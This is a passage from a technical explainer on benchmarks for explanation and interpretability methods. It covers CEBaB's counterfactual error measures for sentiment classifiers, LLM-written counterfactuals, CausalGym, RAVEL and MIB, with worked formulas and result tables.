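The labels also show each aspect's effect on people's ratings, which may differ from its effect on a classifier's. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average and BERT's by 1.42. An explanation of BERT should report BERT's figure, even if BERT gives too much weight to service.

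### From a pair of reviews to an error score

For a review x and its edited version x′, the individual causal concept effect is the change in the classifier's output N:

ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x)

An explanation method has to estimate this change without seeing x′. Suppose a classifier gives the two lobster reviews these probabilities:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
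| Excellent lobster | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| True effect, t | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| A method's estimate, e | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The benchmark compares t and e in three ways:

- **L2 distance** covers both direction and size: ‖t − e‖ = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.20.
- **Cosine distance** covers only direction: 1 − (t · e) / (‖t‖ ‖e‖) = 1 − 0.19 / (0.524 × 0.381) = 0.05.
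- **Norm difference** covers only size: | ‖t‖ − ‖e‖ | = 0.524 − 0.381 = 0.14.

An estimate three times too large would have a cosine distance of zero if it pointed in the right direction, and an estimate with every sign reversed could have a norm difference of zero. The final score, the ICaCE-Error, averages one of these distances over the edit pairs.

### How the methods scored

Besides INLP, CausaLM and the correlational baseline from the CausaLM study, Abraham and colleagues tested four methods:

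- The matching baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review should have, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two.
- The S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.
- TCAV finds a direction that separates representations of texts that mention an aspect from those that don't, and measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction.
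- ConceptSHAP averages how much a concept adds to the prediction when combined with each possible set of the other concepts.

These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better. The random estimate is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
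| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| Correlational baseline | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random estimate | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues judged the matching baseline best overall. INLP effectively tied with it on cosine distance, and the S-Learner had the lowest L2 distance. CausaLM was better than random at predicting the direction of an effect, but not its size.

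The ranking also depended on the classifier and the number of labels. INLP had the best cosine distance only for BERT and RoBERTa with five labels. For GPT-2, it scored 1.00, the same as random. With two labels, the matching baseline had an L2 distance of 0.18 to 0.20 across the four classifiers, while no other method scored below 0.28.

The methods did not all use the same information. The matching baseline and the S-Learner were given the value the aspect should change to, and used predicted labels for the other aspects. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect, so they give the same estimate whether praise for the food should turn into criticism or disappear. Only two of the six possible changes to an aspect are removals, so a separate ranking for those would be a fairer test.

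CausaLM's settings may also have worsened its results. Abraham and colleagues gave the forgetting exercise a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 in the original study, which may have left more of the concept in the representation.

A low L2 distance doesn't always mean that a method has found the effects. With an LSTM and three labels, CausaLM had the lowest L2 distance of any method, 0.53. But its cosine distance was 1.00, and its norm difference, 0.52, was almost the same as its L2 distance. One would expect these values from a method that predicts almost no effect. It beat methods that use more information on this measure because a wrong prediction can be further from the true effect than a prediction of no effect.

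### Why the verdicts on INLP differ

In the CausaLM study, INLP had overestimated every effect. Its success on cosine distance doesn't contradict this, because that measure ignores size. However, in the five-label test on BERT, INLP's estimates seem to have been far too small. The three distances for a pair are related by

‖t − e‖² = (‖t‖ − ‖e‖)² + 2 ‖t‖ ‖e‖ × cosine distance

INLP's average errors of 0.80, 0.73 and 0.59 give lengths of about 0.84 and 0.11. The longer one must be the true effect, because a vector of length 0.11 could hardly account for changes of up to 1.9 stars in BERT's average ratings. This estimate is rough because it treats averages as if they came from a single pair, but the gap between the two lengths is very large.

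With two labels, INLP probably erred in the other direction, overestimating many of the effects. Its norm difference for BERT was 0.50, compared with 0.30 for TCAV, which seems to have predicted almost no effect. INLP could hardly have done so much worse than TCAV otherwise. It therefore has no fixed tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

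| Difference | CausaLM study | CEBaB | Status of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Size only | Direction, size and both | Tested: INLP's rank changes with the measure |
| True effect | Swapping gender or race | Changing an aspect to any other value | INLP can't estimate a swap, but nobody isolated the effect of this mismatch |
| Classifier | INLP used a different one from the model it was explaining | INLP worked more directly on the original model | Conjecture |
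| Control concepts | CausaLM had them and INLP did not | The same | Conjecture |
| Text | Templates, many with small effects | Real reviews, often with large effects | Conjecture |

Feder and colleagues offered the lack of control concepts only as a possible explanation. INLP also lacked these controls in CEBaB, yet it had lower L2 and cosine distances than CausaLM for BERT, so controls alone don't make a method more accurate. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP may have benefited from its closer connection to the original model. Testing this would require running INLP on both datasets with the same classifier and measures, which neither study did.

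### Writing or finding the other text

Gat and colleagues went back to comparing the classifier's outputs on two texts. They either had a language model write the second text or found it among existing reviews.

The matching model was trained on ChatGPT rewrites of each review, some changing the intended aspect and some the wrong one, and on suitable and unsuitable matches from the real reviews. It learned to rank correct rewrites as most similar to the original, followed by suitable matches, wrong rewrites and unsuitable matches. To explain a prediction, it selects the most similar review that has the desired value for the aspect.

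They tested these methods on CEBaB with five models, from DistilBERT to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives the average of the three error measures, using either one text or ten for each estimate:

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
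| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

T5 may have done best partly because it was trained on edits by the same group of crowd workers who wrote the correct answers. But even when ChatGPT was given no example edits, its error was little more than half that of the matching baseline. Good rewriting evidently estimates these effects well. Gat and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that the matching baseline did better than INLP and CausaLM, and did not rerun those two methods.

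Averaging over ten random reviews gave a lower error (0.54) than using the single review chosen by the matching baseline (0.58). Much of the error from a single match therefore seems to come from the quirks of that one review, which matter less in an average. This suggests that the earlier study understated how well simple matching can do, because it used only one match per estimate.

The learned matching method depended heavily on its pool of roughly 700 reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool, its error fell to 0.09. The method could find the right text when the pool contained it, but ordinary reviews were rarely close enough matches.

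Gat and colleagues also propose order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement. A method should rank one change above another only if the first has a larger true average effect. They prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals meet this requirement. The proof assumes that the average prediction is the same for the approximate texts as under the real intervention, so it can't guarantee that a particular language model's rewrites are good enough. They also show that a method based only on observed data can fail the requirement when there is a hidden confounder.

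In a check of the results on another task, GPT-4 rewrote tweets as if the writer had a different age, gender or job, to estimate how these changes affect classifiers that predict the writer's opinion. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for learned matching and 0.66 for random matches.

These results are weaker evidence because GPT-4 also wrote the correct answers. Its tweet for a teenage girl, for example, began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". The measured effect therefore partly reflects GPT-4's stereotypes, and another language model may score well because it shares them.

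### Testing directions inside language models

Later benchmarks test methods that look for a concept inside a language model, including descendants of the 2020 methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method had to find one direction in a representation. The researchers then replaced a base sentence's value along that direction with the value from a source sentence.

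For example, the base might be "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The score for a swap is

log [ P(is) / P(are) before × P(are) / P(is) after ]

If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" was four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log(9 × 4), or about 3.6. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged these scores over layers and tasks.

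They also included a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's for probes, in which a method had to make the model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. As with probes, subtracting the control score gives a method's selectivity. These are some of the results for the model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
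| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the highest score in every model, but probes were more selective in all models with at least 160 million parameters. Alignment search even found effects in an untrained network, so its flexibility evidently accounts for much of its lead.

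The control doesn't show that probes are better, though. A probe has little opportunity to learn the arbitrary task because it is trained only to separate the two kinds of input, while alignment search is trained directly on the words the model should produce. The raw score has a different problem, since it keeps rising after the model has switched to the right word.

### Separating one fact from another

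*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods could change one fact about something without changing others. Suppose a method identifies part of Llama 2's representation of a city as encoding its continent. If researchers replace that part for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo in the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

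The Cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the target fact correctly, and the Iso score is the percentage that leave other facts unchanged. The final score is the average of the two. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with separate tests for new entities and new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
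| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Alignment search trained on both goals | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The adversarial probe finds its directions the same way as RLACE, a successor to INLP. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time.

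A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the target fact but would preserve all the others. Several of the methods therefore did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues used would give a method that changed nothing a score of zero.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The model itself may not store these facts separately, in which case these low scores would not be due to flaws in the methods.

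### Benchmarks for circuits and algorithms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on two kinds of problem. The first is to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that is enough for the model to do a task. This continues the search for important components that began with mediation analysis. The second is to find where a model represents a variable in a proposed algorithm, as in the work on interchange interventions.

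The tasks are choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For circuits, the benchmark uses "faithfulness" in a narrow sense:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where m is the difference in logits between the answers to the original and altered prompts. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with every component disabled and 5 for a circuit that leaves out some unhelpful components. Then f is 1.25. If the aim is to find components that help with the task, this is better than 1. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, it is an error of 0.25. MIB reports a separate score for each aim, combining results for circuits of ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

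Methods that use attribution patching, or that learn which connections to keep, found the best circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

They also warn that the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the model only has to choose the correct name over a random one, rather than produce the correct name without help. The choice of altered prompt can therefore change how two circuits rank, even when the model and the original prompts stay the same.

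Later entries have improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results for finding variables. These methods also need testing on untrained networks, because Sutter and colleagues produced false matches with flexible translations.

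### What a ranking can't settle

Distributed alignment search had the highest raw scores in CausalGym, RAVEL and the part of MIB about variables. In each case, it had been trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark used for scoring. LIME had a similar advantage on tests that delete words. Testing on new examples guards against memorisation, but it can't show that the method would also be best at a different task, such as predicting how a classifier would respond to a rewritten review.

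Results may not carry over to other models or kinds of text either. CEBaB covers only the sentiment of restaurant reviews, CausalGym uses English sentences and a single family of models, and RAVEL's published ranking comes from one model. Huang and colleagues encourage researchers to rerun RAVEL on any new model before choosing a method for it.
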